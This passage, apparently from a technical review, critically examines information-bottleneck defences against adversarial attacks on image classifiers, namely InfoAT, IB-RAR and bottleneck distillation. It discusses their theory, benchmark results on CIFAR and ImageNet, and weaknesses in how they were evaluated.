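3. A network with fixed weights maps each image to one class, so H(ỹ|x) = 0.
4. Therefore I(x; z) ≥ H(ỹ).

This is correct for a whole dataset, where H(ỹ) is the entropy of the labels the network assigns across all images. With ten equally common labels, H(ỹ) is ln(10), or 2.303 nats. But InfoAT needs a separate value for each image, so it uses the entropy of the probabilities for that image. This corresponds to H(ỹ|x), which step 3 sets to zero.

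One could instead treat the probabilities as a real random choice of label. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) considers this case. The formula in step 2 then subtracts the entropy of each image's label probabilities. With ten equally common labels, an image contributes 2.303 − H(p(x)) nats to the mutual information, which is 2.247 for the confident prediction and 1.273 for the unsure one. The unsure prediction therefore carries less information about the image, the opposite of InfoAT's ranking.

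### Mutual information in a deterministic network

A more basic problem is that I(X;Z), the information the representation Z carries about the input X, can be infinite. Amjad and Geiger proved that this happens for almost every choice of weights if the input is continuous and the network has no noise and uses common activation functions such as tanh, sigmoid or leaky ReLU. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, explain that such a network can store the whole input in arbitrarily fine variations of its internal values, even in a layer with few units. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary ReLU units, but Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, report similar problems with them. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021)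 concludes that the IB objective is ill-posed for these networks.

Computing I(X;Z) over a finite training set makes it finite but no more useful. If the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images all have different representations, I(X;Z) is log₂(50,000), or 15.6 bits, whatever the weights are. The value for each image is also 15.6 bits, so it can't be used to tell vulnerable images from robust ones. I(X;Z) changes only when two images start or stop sharing an identical representation, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

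Some earlier studies seemed to observe mutual information changing during training. In 2018, Saxe and colleagues found that it fell in networks with tanh units but not in those with ReLU units. These studies estimated mutual information by sorting the networks' internal values into bins, and Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the changes came from the binning. For a dataset of 4,096 inputs, the estimates approached a constant 8.3 nats, or ln(4,096), as the bins became smaller. The binned estimates measured how tightly images of the same class cluster together.

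Adding noise to the internal values, as VIB does, solves the problem, but InfoAT adds none. In tests by Goldfeld and colleagues, the number of MNIST errors stayed at about 50 when noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.1 was added.

InfoAT is therefore better described as giving more weight to images the network is unsure about. Other researchers use the same quantity without calling it information. EWAT (2021) weights images by the entropy of the network's predictions. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) uses the entropy of a second network's predictions, and finds that entropy on attacked images works better as a weight than entropy on unaltered ones. If Xu and colleagues also used entropy for their initial observation, it is unsurprising, because a network is usually unsure about images close to the boundary between two classes,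 and small perturbations can push those images across it.

### Does the choice of weight matter?

Xu and colleagues compared the entropy weight with MINE, which trains a second network to estimate mutual information. MINE needs many samples, so they computed one estimate per batch and gave every image in the batch the same weight. This version cannot single out vulnerable images, but at its best setting it reached 57.76% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 57.95% for InfoAT. The difference is 19 of the 10,000 test images, though they describe the improvement as significant.

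*InfoAT* also replaces MART's own weight with the entropy weight. With a ResNet-18, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.45% to 48.50% on CIFAR-10 and fell from 26.67% to 26.50% on CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy also dropped by 6 points. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 49.25% to 50.15%. A separate plot in the paper shows entropy weighting ahead of equal weighting, but only under 20-step PGD. These results provide little evidence that the entropy weight itself improves robustness under strong attacks.

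### Raising information on attacked images

The bottleneck normally lowers I(X;Z), but InfoAT's last loss term, −β · I(x′; z′), trains the network to keep more information about adversarial images. Xu and colleagues argue that networks learn robust features from these images and should therefore retain as much information about them as possible. In a plotted ablation under 20-step PGD, this term did better than the same term with its sign reversed, either version applied to clean images, or no term at all.

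In practice the term discourages confidence on attacked images by raising the entropy of the prediction. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2020) adds a similar term to adversarial training and describes it as a penalty on overconfident outputs. If the label is treated as a random draw from the predicted probabilities, higher entropy for each image means the label carries less information about the image. The term might then be closer to an ordinary bottleneck than its derivation suggests.

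### InfoAT's scores on CIFAR-10

Xu and colleagues give these accuracies for a ResNet-18 at 8/255. "Logit gap" is PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss.

| Attack | PGD training | TRADES | MART | InfoAT | InfoAT minus TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 83.56% | 82.21% | 79.24% | 83.23% | 1.02 |
| FGSM | 63.21% | 63.40% | 63.74% | 67.23% | 3.83 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 51.47% | 53.92% | 56.01% | 57.95% | 4.03 |
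| PGD, 100 steps | 49.54% | 52.66% | 54.79% | 56.15% | 3.49 |
| Logit gap, 20 steps | 51.23% | 51.81% | 51.12% | 52.91% | 1.10 |
| Logit gap, 100 steps | 49.51% | 50.56% | 49.76% | 51.17% | 0.61 |
| AutoAttack | 47.25% | 49.59% | 48.45% | 49.67% | 0.08 |

InfoAT's lead over TRADES is 4.03 points under 20-step PGD and 0.08 points, or eight test images, under AutoAttack. Xu and colleagues do not report the spread between runs, and the 0.08-point difference could easily be chance. The number of attack steps explains little of the drop, since the lead is still 3.49 points after 100 steps. Changing only the 20-step attack's loss from cross-entropy to the logit gap reduces the lead to 1.10 points.

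Results for the other networks and datasets are somewhat better. Each cell gives TRADES, then InfoAT:

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | AutoAttack gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.21% / 83.23% | 53.92% / 57.95% | 49.59% / 49.67% | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 84.93% / 85.62% | 56.48% / 60.46% | 52.35% / 52.86% | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.27% / 58.23% | 28.89% / 34.08% | 24.56% / 26.76% | 2.20 |
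| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 56.75% / 60.29% | 31.31% / 35.55% | 27.09% / 28.99% | 1.90 |

On CIFAR-100, InfoAT gains about 2 points of robust accuracy over the weaker baseline but very little over MART. MART scores 26.67% with the ResNet-18 and 28.53% with the WideResNet, only 0.09 and 0.46 points below InfoAT. InfoAT's clean accuracy is more than 4 points higher than MART's with both networks, so it offers a better combination of clean and robust accuracy than either baseline.

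Even that advantage depends on the choice of baseline. Compared with the ResNet-18 trained with PGD and weight averaging in Pan and Yao's benchmark, InfoAT is 0.9 points more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images but 0.8 points less accurate under AutoAttack.

### Why PGD and AutoAttack disagree

Accuracy under AutoAttack is 4.3 points lower than under 20-step PGD for the TRADES network, and 8.3 points lower for the InfoAT network. PGD therefore misses an existing adversarial example on roughly twice as many images with InfoAT as with TRADES.

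PGD with cross-entropy tries to lower the probability of the correct class, which is not always the best way to change the label. Suppose the network gives a cat probabilities of 0.40 for "cat", 0.35 for "dog" and 0.25 for "deer", and the attacker can reach only two other predictions:

| Cat, dog, deer | Predicted label | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36, 0.32, 0.32 | Cat | 1.02 | 0.48 |
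| 0.38, 0.42, 0.20 | Dog | 0.97 | 1.31 |

PGD selects the first row because its cross-entropy loss is higher, and the attack fails. An attack on the logit gap would select the second row and succeed. If the logits are multiplied by ten, the second row has the higher cross-entropy. This problem arises when probabilities are spread over several classes, and InfoAT's entropy term increases that spread on attacked images. This probably explains much of the difference between InfoAT's PGD and AutoAttack scores.

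The same thing had already happened with GAIRAT, a 2020 method that weights images by how many PGD steps it takes to fool the network. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) multiplied its logits by a constant and then attacked it with PGD. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 55% to 44%, about the same as that of the 2018 network of Mądry and colleagues.

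In *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) studied several methods that give vulnerable images more weight, including GAIRAT and MART. Almost all were more robust than ordinary adversarial training under PGD but less robust under the strongest attack. The researchers traced this to the logit margin, the gap between the logit of the correct class and the highest wrong one. Under ordinary adversarial training, the margins formed two groups, one with large values and one with values close to zero. Under the weighted methods, nearly all the margins were close to zero, so the weighting had made the safe images more vulnerable without making the vulnerable ones safer.

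GAIRAT's formula shows how this can happen. An image that the model misclassifies immediately under PGD gets a weight of almost 1, one that withstands 5 of the 10 steps gets 0.12, and one that withstands all 10 gets about 0.000006. Training then does almost nothing to keep the last image robust. In *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training*, Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023) also found that GAIRAT and a similar method, MAIL, did worse under AutoAttack and the logit-gap attack. Their own weighting adds a constant so that no image loses all its influence. Kanai and colleagues instead keep the weights equal and use a different loss for images with small margins, which widened those margins and improved accuracy under AutoAttack.

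InfoAT applies its weight only to the extra penalty and leaves the cross-entropy term at full strength for every image. This may be why it stayed slightly ahead of TRADES under AutoAttack while GAIRAT fell so far.

Xu and colleagues tested for gradient obfuscation and found no sign of it. PGD was stronger than FGSM, the loss surfaces around images were smooth, and InfoAT outperformed the other methods in most cases against attacks without access to the gradients. The AutoAttack score supports their finding, since badly obfuscated gradients would usually produce a much larger drop in accuracy. But a smooth loss can still misdirect an attack. Their adaptive attack, which used InfoAT's own training objective, had the same weakness and left accuracy at 57.08%, more than 7 points higher than under AutoAttack.

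### IB-RAR's loss and channel mask

IB-RAR applies the bottleneck to the network's layers and does not weight individual images. With adversarial training, the loss in *IB-RAR* is

minimise L(x′, y) + α · Σₗ I(X, Tₗ) − β · Σₗ I(Y, Tₗ),

where Tₗ is the output of layer l. The method computes HSIC in place of mutual information, so this is the HBaR loss with different symbols, and it avoids the problem of infinite values. IB-RAR makes two changes.

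First, IB-RAR includes only some layers in the sums. The researchers trained a separate network for each candidate layer, without adversarial training, and kept the layers that improved accuracy under PGD. In VGG16, these were the last convolutional block and the first two fully connected layers.

Second, it switches off some of the channels in the last convolutional layer. A channel is the output of one filter across the whole image. IB-RAR multiplies each channel f by a mask value φ:

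φ = 1 if I(f, Y) is at or above a threshold, and 0 otherwise

The threshold removes the 5% of channels that depend least on the label. VGG16 has 512 channels in this layer, so the mask removes about 26.

The paper recommends setting α to a tenth of β so that compression does not remove useful information, but lists α as ten times β in its settings for both VGG16 and ResNet-18.

### Gains from IB-RAR with adversarial training

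The researchers tested IB-RAR with PGD training, TRADES and MART under five attacks: 10-step PGD, FGSM, Carlini–Wagner, FAB and NI-FGSM, an iterative version of FGSM with momentum. The table gives the gain in percentage points, averaged over the five attacks. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Dataset and network | With PGD training | With TRADES | With MART | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
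| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.07 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 1.33 |
| Tiny ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.49 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 4.3 | 5.3 | 7.8 | 5.78 |

IB-RAR's headline gain of 3.07 points is for VGG16 on CIFAR-10. With the more modern ResNet-18 on the same dataset, the method barely improves PGD training or TRADES.

An average over attacks is also a poor measure of robustness, because an attacker would use whichever attack works best. AutoAttack would give a better estimate, but the researchers used only one of its four attacks, FAB. Under FAB, IB-RAR raised VGG16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.2 points with PGD training, 2.0 with TRADES and 4.2 with MART. The changes under the PGD attack were smaller, at 2.6, 0.2 and −0.3 points, whereas InfoAT gains mainly under PGD. However, at least one of the attacks other than PGD barely worked, since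 Carlini–Wagner reduced a PGD-trained ResNet-18's accuracy only from 75.05% on clean images to 74.09%.

The baselines are also weak. That ResNet-18's clean accuracy is nearly 10 points below that of the PGD-trained ResNet-18 in the HBaR study, and the gap is larger on CIFAR-100. There, the PGD-trained WideResNet-28-10 in *IB-RAR* has 39.88% accuracy on clean images and 9.74% under 10-step PGD, and IB-RAR raises the latter to 16.60%. The HBaR study's PGD-trained WideResNet-28-10 was 20 points more accurate on clean images and scored above 16.60% even under AutoAttack, a much harder test. IB-RAR's large CIFAR-100 gains may therefore come from partly repairing a poor training recipe, which used only 60 epochs and unusually strong weight decay.

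Some direct evidence suggests that the information terms help training get started. A VGG16 trained with MART on SVHN got stuck at 19.587% accuracy, which is the share of the most common digit in the test set, so it was probably giving every image the same label. Using the IB-RAR loss for only the first pass through the data solved the problem. The IB-RAR paper notes that changing the learning rate or batch size could also solve it.

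### IB-RAR without adversarial training

IB-RAR also reached 35.86% under 10-step PGD on CIFAR-10 without any adversarial training, using VGG16. Applying the penalty to all layers gave 25.61%. An ablation separates the effect of the loss from that of the mask:

| Training | VGG16, clean | VGG16, PGD | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 89.99% | 0.10% | 92.19% | 0.00% |
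| Mask only | 89.41% | 0.16% | 92.41% | 0.00% |
| Information terms only | 92.03% | 12.39% | 93.32% | 3.85% |
| Both | 91.50% | 35.86% | 93.13% | 5.37% |

The result depends heavily on the network, since the full method gives a ResNet-18 only 5.37%. Oddly, removing 5% of the channels also nearly triples VGG16's robust accuracy, although the same mask has no effect by itself.

An adaptive attack that ran PGD on the full IB-RAR loss instead of cross-entropy cut VGG16's accuracy from 35.86% to 15.38% after 10 steps. With 100 steps, accuracy was 22.64%, although a longer attack should lower it at least as much. The attack was therefore unreliable, and the true robust accuracy could be well below 15%. The paper nevertheless concludes that the method is robust to adaptive attacks.

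The adaptive attack did not weaken the version with adversarial training, which kept 45.97% accuracy after 10 steps, compared with 45.03% under ordinary PGD. Under 100-step PGD, IB-RAR raised the accuracy of PGD-trained VGG16 from 42.01% to 44.60%. Most of that network's robustness comes from adversarial training, which *IB-RAR* acknowledges bottleneck methods alone cannot match.

### Which images should the information term use?

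IB-RAR computes its information terms on clean images, even during adversarial training. The researchers also tried attacked images, replacing I(X, Tₗ) with I(X + δ, Tₗ). Accuracy under PGD rose or stayed about the same, but accuracy under the other attacks fell. They suggest that the penalty then removes information specific to PGD examples, which does not help against perturbations from other attacks. If so, using attacked images gives up the main advantage claimed for bottlenecks, which is that the defender need not know the attack in advance.

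## Bottleneck distillation from adversarially trained teachers

InfoAT and IB-RAR compute their information terms from the network being trained, whereas information bottleneck distillation (IBD) gets them from a teacher network that has already been adversarially trained. ResNet-18 students trained with IBD reach about 52% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, more than HBaR or InfoAT. However, most of the gain over plain adversarial training comes from copying the teacher's predictions, a technique already used in methods that were not described in terms of a bottleneck.

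### How a robust teacher trains a student

In distillation, a student network learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher network, which is usually larger. A dataset might give a picture of a cat the hard label "cat", while a teacher gives it a soft label, such as probabilities of 0.6 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.1 for "deer". Suppose one student predicts 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and a second matches the teacher exactly. The first has the lower cross-entropy loss on the hard label (0.11 against 0.51), but the second has the lower loss on the soft label (0.90 against 1.21).

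The student can also inherit robustness. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019), an adversarially trained ResNet-18 teacher had 44.46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, and its students reached most of that accuracy after training only on clean images. Students of an ordinary ResNet-18 had no useful robustness.

Later methods also train the student on attacked images. In *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021) dropped the hard labels. Their method, RSLAD, trains the student to match the teacher's clean-image prediction on both the clean image and its attacked version. They point out that TRADES already works like this, except that the network is its own teacher. With a TRADES-trained WideResNet-34-10 as the teacher, a ResNet-18 trained with RSLAD reached 51.49% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 49.23% for TRADES alone.

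### The IBD loss

Kuang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Information Bottleneck Distillation*, start from the CEB objective. CEB penalises what the representation Z reveals about the image beyond its label. IBD instead penalises what Z reveals beyond the teacher's internal features T:

minimise −I(Z;Y) + β · I(X;Z|T)

The loss they train with is

minimise (1 − α) · L(S(x), T(x)) + α · L(S(x′), T(x)) + β · Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · (tᵢ(x′) − sⱼ(x′))².

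- S(x) and T(x) are the predictions of the student and the teacher, and L is the cross-entropy between them. These two terms stand in for the information about the label.
- x′ is the attacked image.
- tᵢ and sⱼ are features from layer i of the teacher and layer j of the student, resized to match and averaged over channels. This term stands in for compression.
- aᵢⱼ is an attention weight, a learned number that sets how strongly student layer j should match teacher layer i.

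Kuang and colleagues set α to 0.9 and β to 0.8. Each update works as follows:

1. Run the clean image through the teacher to get the soft label.
2. Attack the student with ten PGD steps of 2/255, looking for the image x′ that changes its prediction most.
3. Run x′ through both networks and compare their features.
4. Update the student and the attention weights. The teacher stays fixed.

### Does the derivation justify the name?

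The penalty is half the squared distance between the student's and teacher's features, which is an upper bound on I(X;Z|T). The derivation follows CEB's, with the teacher's features in place of the class mean.

But the bound no longer rewards compression. CEB pulls every cat towards the same point, whereas IBD pulls each cat towards wherever the teacher puts it. Suppose the class mean for cats is (3, 0), and the teacher's features for two cat pictures are (2.5, 0.5) and (3.5, −0.5):

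| Student's features for the two cats | CEB penalty per image | IBD penalty per image |
|---|---|---|
| Both at (3, 0) | 0 | 0.25 nats |
| Same as the teacher's | 0.25 nats | 0 |

CEB gives a perfect score to a student that discards the difference between the two cats, but IBD penalises it, so a student trained with IBD compresses only as much as its teacher does.

If the teacher's features T differ for every training image, they identify the image, and Z can add no information about it. The bounded quantity, I(X;Z|T), is then zero for every possible student, so any effect on training comes from the gap between the bound and the true value.

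Without the feature term, IBD is almost the same as RSLAD. RSLAD uses KL divergence and IBD uses cross-entropy, but these losses differ only by the entropy of the teacher's prediction, which the student cannot change. Kuang and colleagues acknowledge that their objective resembles conventional distillation, and name the robust teacher and the bottleneck derivation as the differences. RSLAD also has a robust teacher, so IBD is best described as robust distillation with feature matching.

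### Results on CIFAR and ImageNet

Kuang and colleagues compared the methods on a PreActResNet-18 at 8/255. All the bottleneck methods in the table include adversarial training.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 82.97% | 47.73% | 57.75% | 24.01% |
| TRADES | 83.74% | 49.58% | 58.57% | 25.27% |
| CEB | 82.87% | 48.87% | 55.17% | 25.36% |
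| HBaR | 84.13% | 49.77% | 59.53% | 26.62% |
| InfoAT | 83.17% | 49.92% | 58.23% | 26.76% |
| RSLAD | 83.38% | 51.52% | 57.72% | 26.73% |
| IBD | 83.17% | 52.11% | 58.10% | 29.21% |
| The teacher, a WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% | 57.16% | 26.78% |

The three earlier bottleneck methods are within a point of TRADES on CIFAR-10, and the two distillation methods are 2 to 2.5 points above it. IBD's lead over RSLAD is 0.59 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.48 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 lead may depend on the teacher, since it was 0.65 points in a 2026 comparison that used a different one. Kuang and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint by its PGD accuracy on the test images, which slightly inflates all the scores.

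Distillation nearly eliminated the usual decline in robustness late in training. Between the best and last checkpoints, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 6.2 points for PGD training, 2.6 for TRADES, 0.2 for RSLAD and 0.1 for IBD. IBD also showed no sign of gradient obfuscation, since its accuracy under the gradient-free Square Attack was 58.34%, well above its accuracy under the full AutoAttack.

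Kuang and colleagues also trained an IBD student without adversarial examples. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 25.49%, while CEB and HBaR without adversarial training scored zero. But the student's teacher had been trained adversarially, and a student can inherit a teacher's robustness even when it trains only on clean images, so the result doesn't show that a bottleneck can replace adversarial training.

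With a WideResNet-34-10 student, IBD reached 55.65% robust accuracy, or 57.18% with adversarial weight perturbation. Weight perturbation alone reached 56.17%. Combining it with another distillation method gave 56.94%, with clean accuracy 1.1 points higher than IBD's. On the leaderboard from Croce and colleagues, a network of the same architecture, trained with stronger augmentation and no separate teacher, reached 88.71% clean and 57.81% robust accuracy.

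On ImageNet, they used one-step attacks to train a ResNet-50:

| Training | Clean, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | Clean, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 65.95% | 35.22% | 60.16% | 24.82% |
| RSLAD | 63.64% | 38.35% | 60.64% | 26.53% |
| IBD | 62.03% | 40.94% | 59.10% | 27.74% |

The teacher was also a ResNet-50, with 64.02% clean accuracy and 34.96% under AutoAttack, apparently at 4/255. If so, the IBD student was 5 points less accurate than its teacher on clean images and 7 points less accurate under attack. The experiment shows that IBD improves one-step training, but there would be little reason to use the student instead of the teacher, which is the same size.

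### Soft labels and feature matching, tested separately

Two ablations on CIFAR-10 separate the parts of the loss. The student is a ResNet-18 and the teacher a WideResNet-34-10.

| Labels | Feature matching | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Attention | 85.25% | 48.35% |
| Soft, from an ordinary network | Attention | 86.38% | 43.79% |
| Soft, from the robust teacher | None | 83.37% | 51.48% |
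| Soft, from the robust teacher | Fixed pairs of layers | 83.10% | 51.61% |
| Soft, from the robust teacher | Attention | 83.17% | 52.11% |

Replacing hard labels with the teacher's soft labels adds 3.8 points of robust accuracy, while feature matching, the supposed compression term, adds 0.6. Without feature matching, the method scores within 0.04 points of RSLAD, as expected if the two are nearly the same method.

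Even the 0.6-point difference is uncertain because Kuang and colleagues report no repeated runs. They give two results for a ResNet-18 student with a ResNet-18 teacher, 51.46% and 50.52%. If the teacher was the same network in both cases, chance alone can produce a bigger difference than feature matching does.

### Stronger teachers

A better teacher does not always produce a better student. Kuang and colleagues tried five, and the table gives accuracy under AutoAttack:

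| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | ResNet-18 student | WideResNet-34-10 student |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 48.71% | 50.52% | 53.94% |
| ResNet-34 | 50.57% | 49.84% | 54.17% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 53.08% | 52.11% | 55.65% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 56.82% | 51.64% | 55.71% |
| "WideResNet-76-10" | 64.25% | 51.96% | 57.12% |

The last teacher is 11 points more robust than the WideResNet-34-10, but the ResNet-18 student gains nothing from it. Kuang and colleagues attribute this to the difference in architecture. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) proposes another cause, the teacher's confidence on images whose robust features the student cannot learn. It proves that, in a simplified two-layer network, confident labels on these images make the student memorise noise, while uncertain labels let it ignore the images. Its experiments on real images support this, and suggest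 choosing teachers by how uncertain they are about the images whose robust features the student cannot learn.

The last teacher's scores almost exactly match those of a WideResNet-70-16 on RobustBench that was trained with synthetic images, so it is probably that network, mislabelled. If so, the small student gained little from the synthetic images used to train its teacher. A PreActResNet-18 trained directly on 100 million synthetic images has 58.50% robust accuracy on the same leaderboard, 6.5 points more than the student.

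### A second teacher trained on clean images

IBD's clean accuracy is about 83%, a little below that of TRADES. In July 2026, Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues tried to raise this accuracy by adding a teacher trained only on clean images. They tested two versions in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*. M(t, s) denotes the weighted sum of squared feature differences in the IBD loss.

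In double distillation, the student learns its predictions for clean images from the clean teacher and its predictions for attacked images from the robust one. It matches only the robust teacher's features:

minimise (1 − α) · L(S(x), T_clean(x)) + α · L(S(x′), T_rob(x′)) + β · M(t_rob(x′), s(x′))

Joint distillation uses the same labels but matches the features of both teachers, each on its own kind of image:

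minimise (1 − α) · L(S(x), T_clean(x)) + α · L(S(x′), T_rob(x′)) + β · [ (1 − α) · M(t_clean(x), s(x)) + α · M(t_rob(x′), s(x′)) ]

Both teachers are WideResNet-34-10s on CIFAR-10, and the student is a PreActResNet-18. With α = 0.9, clean images have one-ninth the weight of attacked ones.

| Method | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBD | 83.25% | 60.10% | 54.53% | 51.81% |
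| Double distillation | 84.08% | 60.84% | 54.71% | 51.69% |
| Joint distillation | 84.02% | 60.86% | 54.77% | 51.89% |

Joint distillation raises IBD's clean accuracy by 0.77 points. Robust accuracy rises by 0.08 points, which corresponds to eight test images, and the paper has no repeated runs, so robustness is best treated as unchanged.

Takahashi and colleagues rank methods by the harmonic mean of clean and robust accuracy, 2ab/(a + b), where joint distillation scores 64.16 and IBD 63.87. A result in their appendix weakens the case for the second teacher: plain IBD with α = 0.85 and lighter regularisation scores 64.19, with 83.65% clean accuracy and 52.07% under AutoAttack. The lead over RSLAD is also smaller than their table implies, because the table lists RSLAD at 62.91, but its clean and robust accuracies of 83.40% and 51.49% give 63.67.

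They also adjusted the balance between the teachers automatically during training. This raised joint distillation's clean accuracy to 86.77% but lowered its robust accuracy to 47.14%, so using two teachers did not remove the trade-off.

### Attention weights that became uniform

In these experiments, weight decay applied to every trained parameter, including those that compute the attention weights. Within about a dozen passes through the data, all the attention weights had become equal. With four student layers, for example, each would get a weight of 0.25, so the teacher's last layer would guide the student's first layer as strongly as its last.

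Takahashi and colleagues then removed the attention module. In a third set of runs, they exempted the module and the student's bias terms from weight decay and trained with 20 attack steps instead of ten. The attention weights then concentrated on a few pairs of layers. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Attention | IBD | Double distillation | Joint distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
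| Became uniform | 83.25% / 51.81% | 84.08% / 51.69% | 84.02% / 51.89% |
| Removed | 83.25% / 51.93% | 84.38% / 51.22% | 84.04% / 51.36% |
| Became concentrated | 83.62% / 51.78% | 84.37% / 51.40% | 84.38% / 51.39% |

Without its attention module, IBD classified 12 more adversarial test images correctly. Its robust accuracy varies by only 0.15 points across all three set-ups, so it hardly matters which layers the student matches or whether it learns to choose them. The paper does not specify whether removing the module also removed feature matching or left it in place with equal weights. If feature matching was also removed, the whole compression term would be unnecessary.

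Removing attention lowered robust accuracy by about half a point for the methods with two teachers. Takahashi and colleagues conclude that attention is useful early in training, before the weights become equal. They report that clean accuracy fell, but their own figures show it rose slightly.

### Student size and CIFAR-100

The benefit of a clean teacher grows with the size of the student:

| Student's weights | IBD, clean | IBD, AutoAttack | Joint, clean | Joint, AutoAttack |
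|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 78.87% | 44.29% | 79.56% | 43.55% |
| 5 million | 81.91% | 48.82% | 82.07% | 48.11% |
| 11 million | 83.62% | 51.78% | 84.02% | 51.89% |
| 21 million | 83.93% | 53.52% | 85.08% | 53.36% |

Adding the second teacher lowers robust accuracy by 0.7 points in the two smallest students, presumably because they lack the capacity to imitate two very different networks. In the largest student, it raises clean accuracy by 1.2 points and lowers robust accuracy by 0.2 points.

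The results on CIFAR-100 are similar. Clean accuracy rises from 58.28% with IBD to 59.45% with joint distillation, and accuracy under AutoAttack falls from 29.04% to 28.79%. The harmonic mean of the two accuracies rises from 38.76 to 38.79.

### Counting the teachers in the cost

On CIFAR-10, even with joint distillation, the standard 11-million-weight student is about a point less accurate than the TRADES teacher that Kuang and colleagues used, both on clean images and under AutoAttack, but it has a quarter as many weights. The 21-million-weight jointly distilled student slightly beats that teacher on both measures with less than half the weights, which is the best argument for the method.

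Distilling the standard student with IBD took 260 minutes on an Nvidia H100 GPU, and adding the clean teacher took about 1.5 times as long. Neither figure includes training the teachers. A forward pass through a WideResNet-34-10 takes about 12 times as much computation as one through a ResNet-18. Counting in ResNet-18 forward passes, the approximate computation per training step is:

| Training step | ResNet-18 forward passes |
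|---|---|
| TRADES on the ResNet-18 itself | 27 |
| IBD, including two passes through the teacher | 51 |
| TRADES on the WideResNet-34-10 teacher | 324 |

If the teacher and student train for the same number of steps, the pair takes about 14 times as much computation as training the ResNet-18 with TRADES. The clean teacher adds another 36 passes per step. Kuang and colleagues list the computation needed to train the teacher as a limitation. It matters less to someone who can download a teacher or use one for many students, but unlike bottleneck training without attacks, IBD saves no computation.

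Small networks can do as well without a separate teacher. RobustBench lists a ResNet-18 trained with stronger augmentation at 85.71% clean and 52.48% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy is higher than that of every ResNet-18 student described above.

### Bottleneck terms at the largest scale

There appears to be no published test of a bottleneck term added to the strongest CIFAR-10 recipe, which trains large networks on tens of millions of synthetic images, though one could have gone unnoticed. The closest work is by Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*. Like IBD, they match the student's features on attacked images to those of a fixed network, but that network is the diffusion model that generated the synthetic images. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack:

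| Dataset and network | Synthetic images | Without matching | With matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% / 67.31% | 93.17% / 67.86% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.35% / 71.31% | 95.13% / 72.03% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 74.40% / 54.34% | 76.30% / 56.42% |

Feature matching therefore still helps at this scale, but apparently not through compression. Huang and colleagues counted the feature directions a WideResNet-28-10 needed to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. Matching raised the number from 14 to 42 without synthetic images and from 11 to 15 with them. This number measures dimension, not mutual information, but a bottleneck would suggest that it should fall.

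On ImageNet, MIMIR, the pre-training method with an HSIC penalty, truly combines the two defences, although it uses no synthetic images. To isolate the penalty's effect better than the leaderboard can, Xu and colleagues pre-trained a small vision transformer on attacked images with and without the penalty, then fine-tuned both versions with two-step adversarial training. The penalty raised clean accuracy from 69.96% to 70.78% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 36.90% to 38.16%. In three repeated runs of a similar set-up, PGD accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.08 points, so the gain is probably real. A stronger attack during fine-tuning and three times as many passes through the data added another 8 points.

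The penalty's weight needs careful tuning. On CIFAR-10 with a still smaller transformer, the best setting raised accuracy under PGD from 46.28% to 47.60%. A weight ten times smaller gave 46.19%, and one a hundred times larger gave 43.17%. Part of the theoretical argument for the penalty assumes that the perturbation is independent of the image, which is not true of adversarial perturbations.

Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned their pre-trained networks on clean images only. The resulting networks scored at most 0.55% on CIFAR-10 and 0.20% on ImageNet under PGD.
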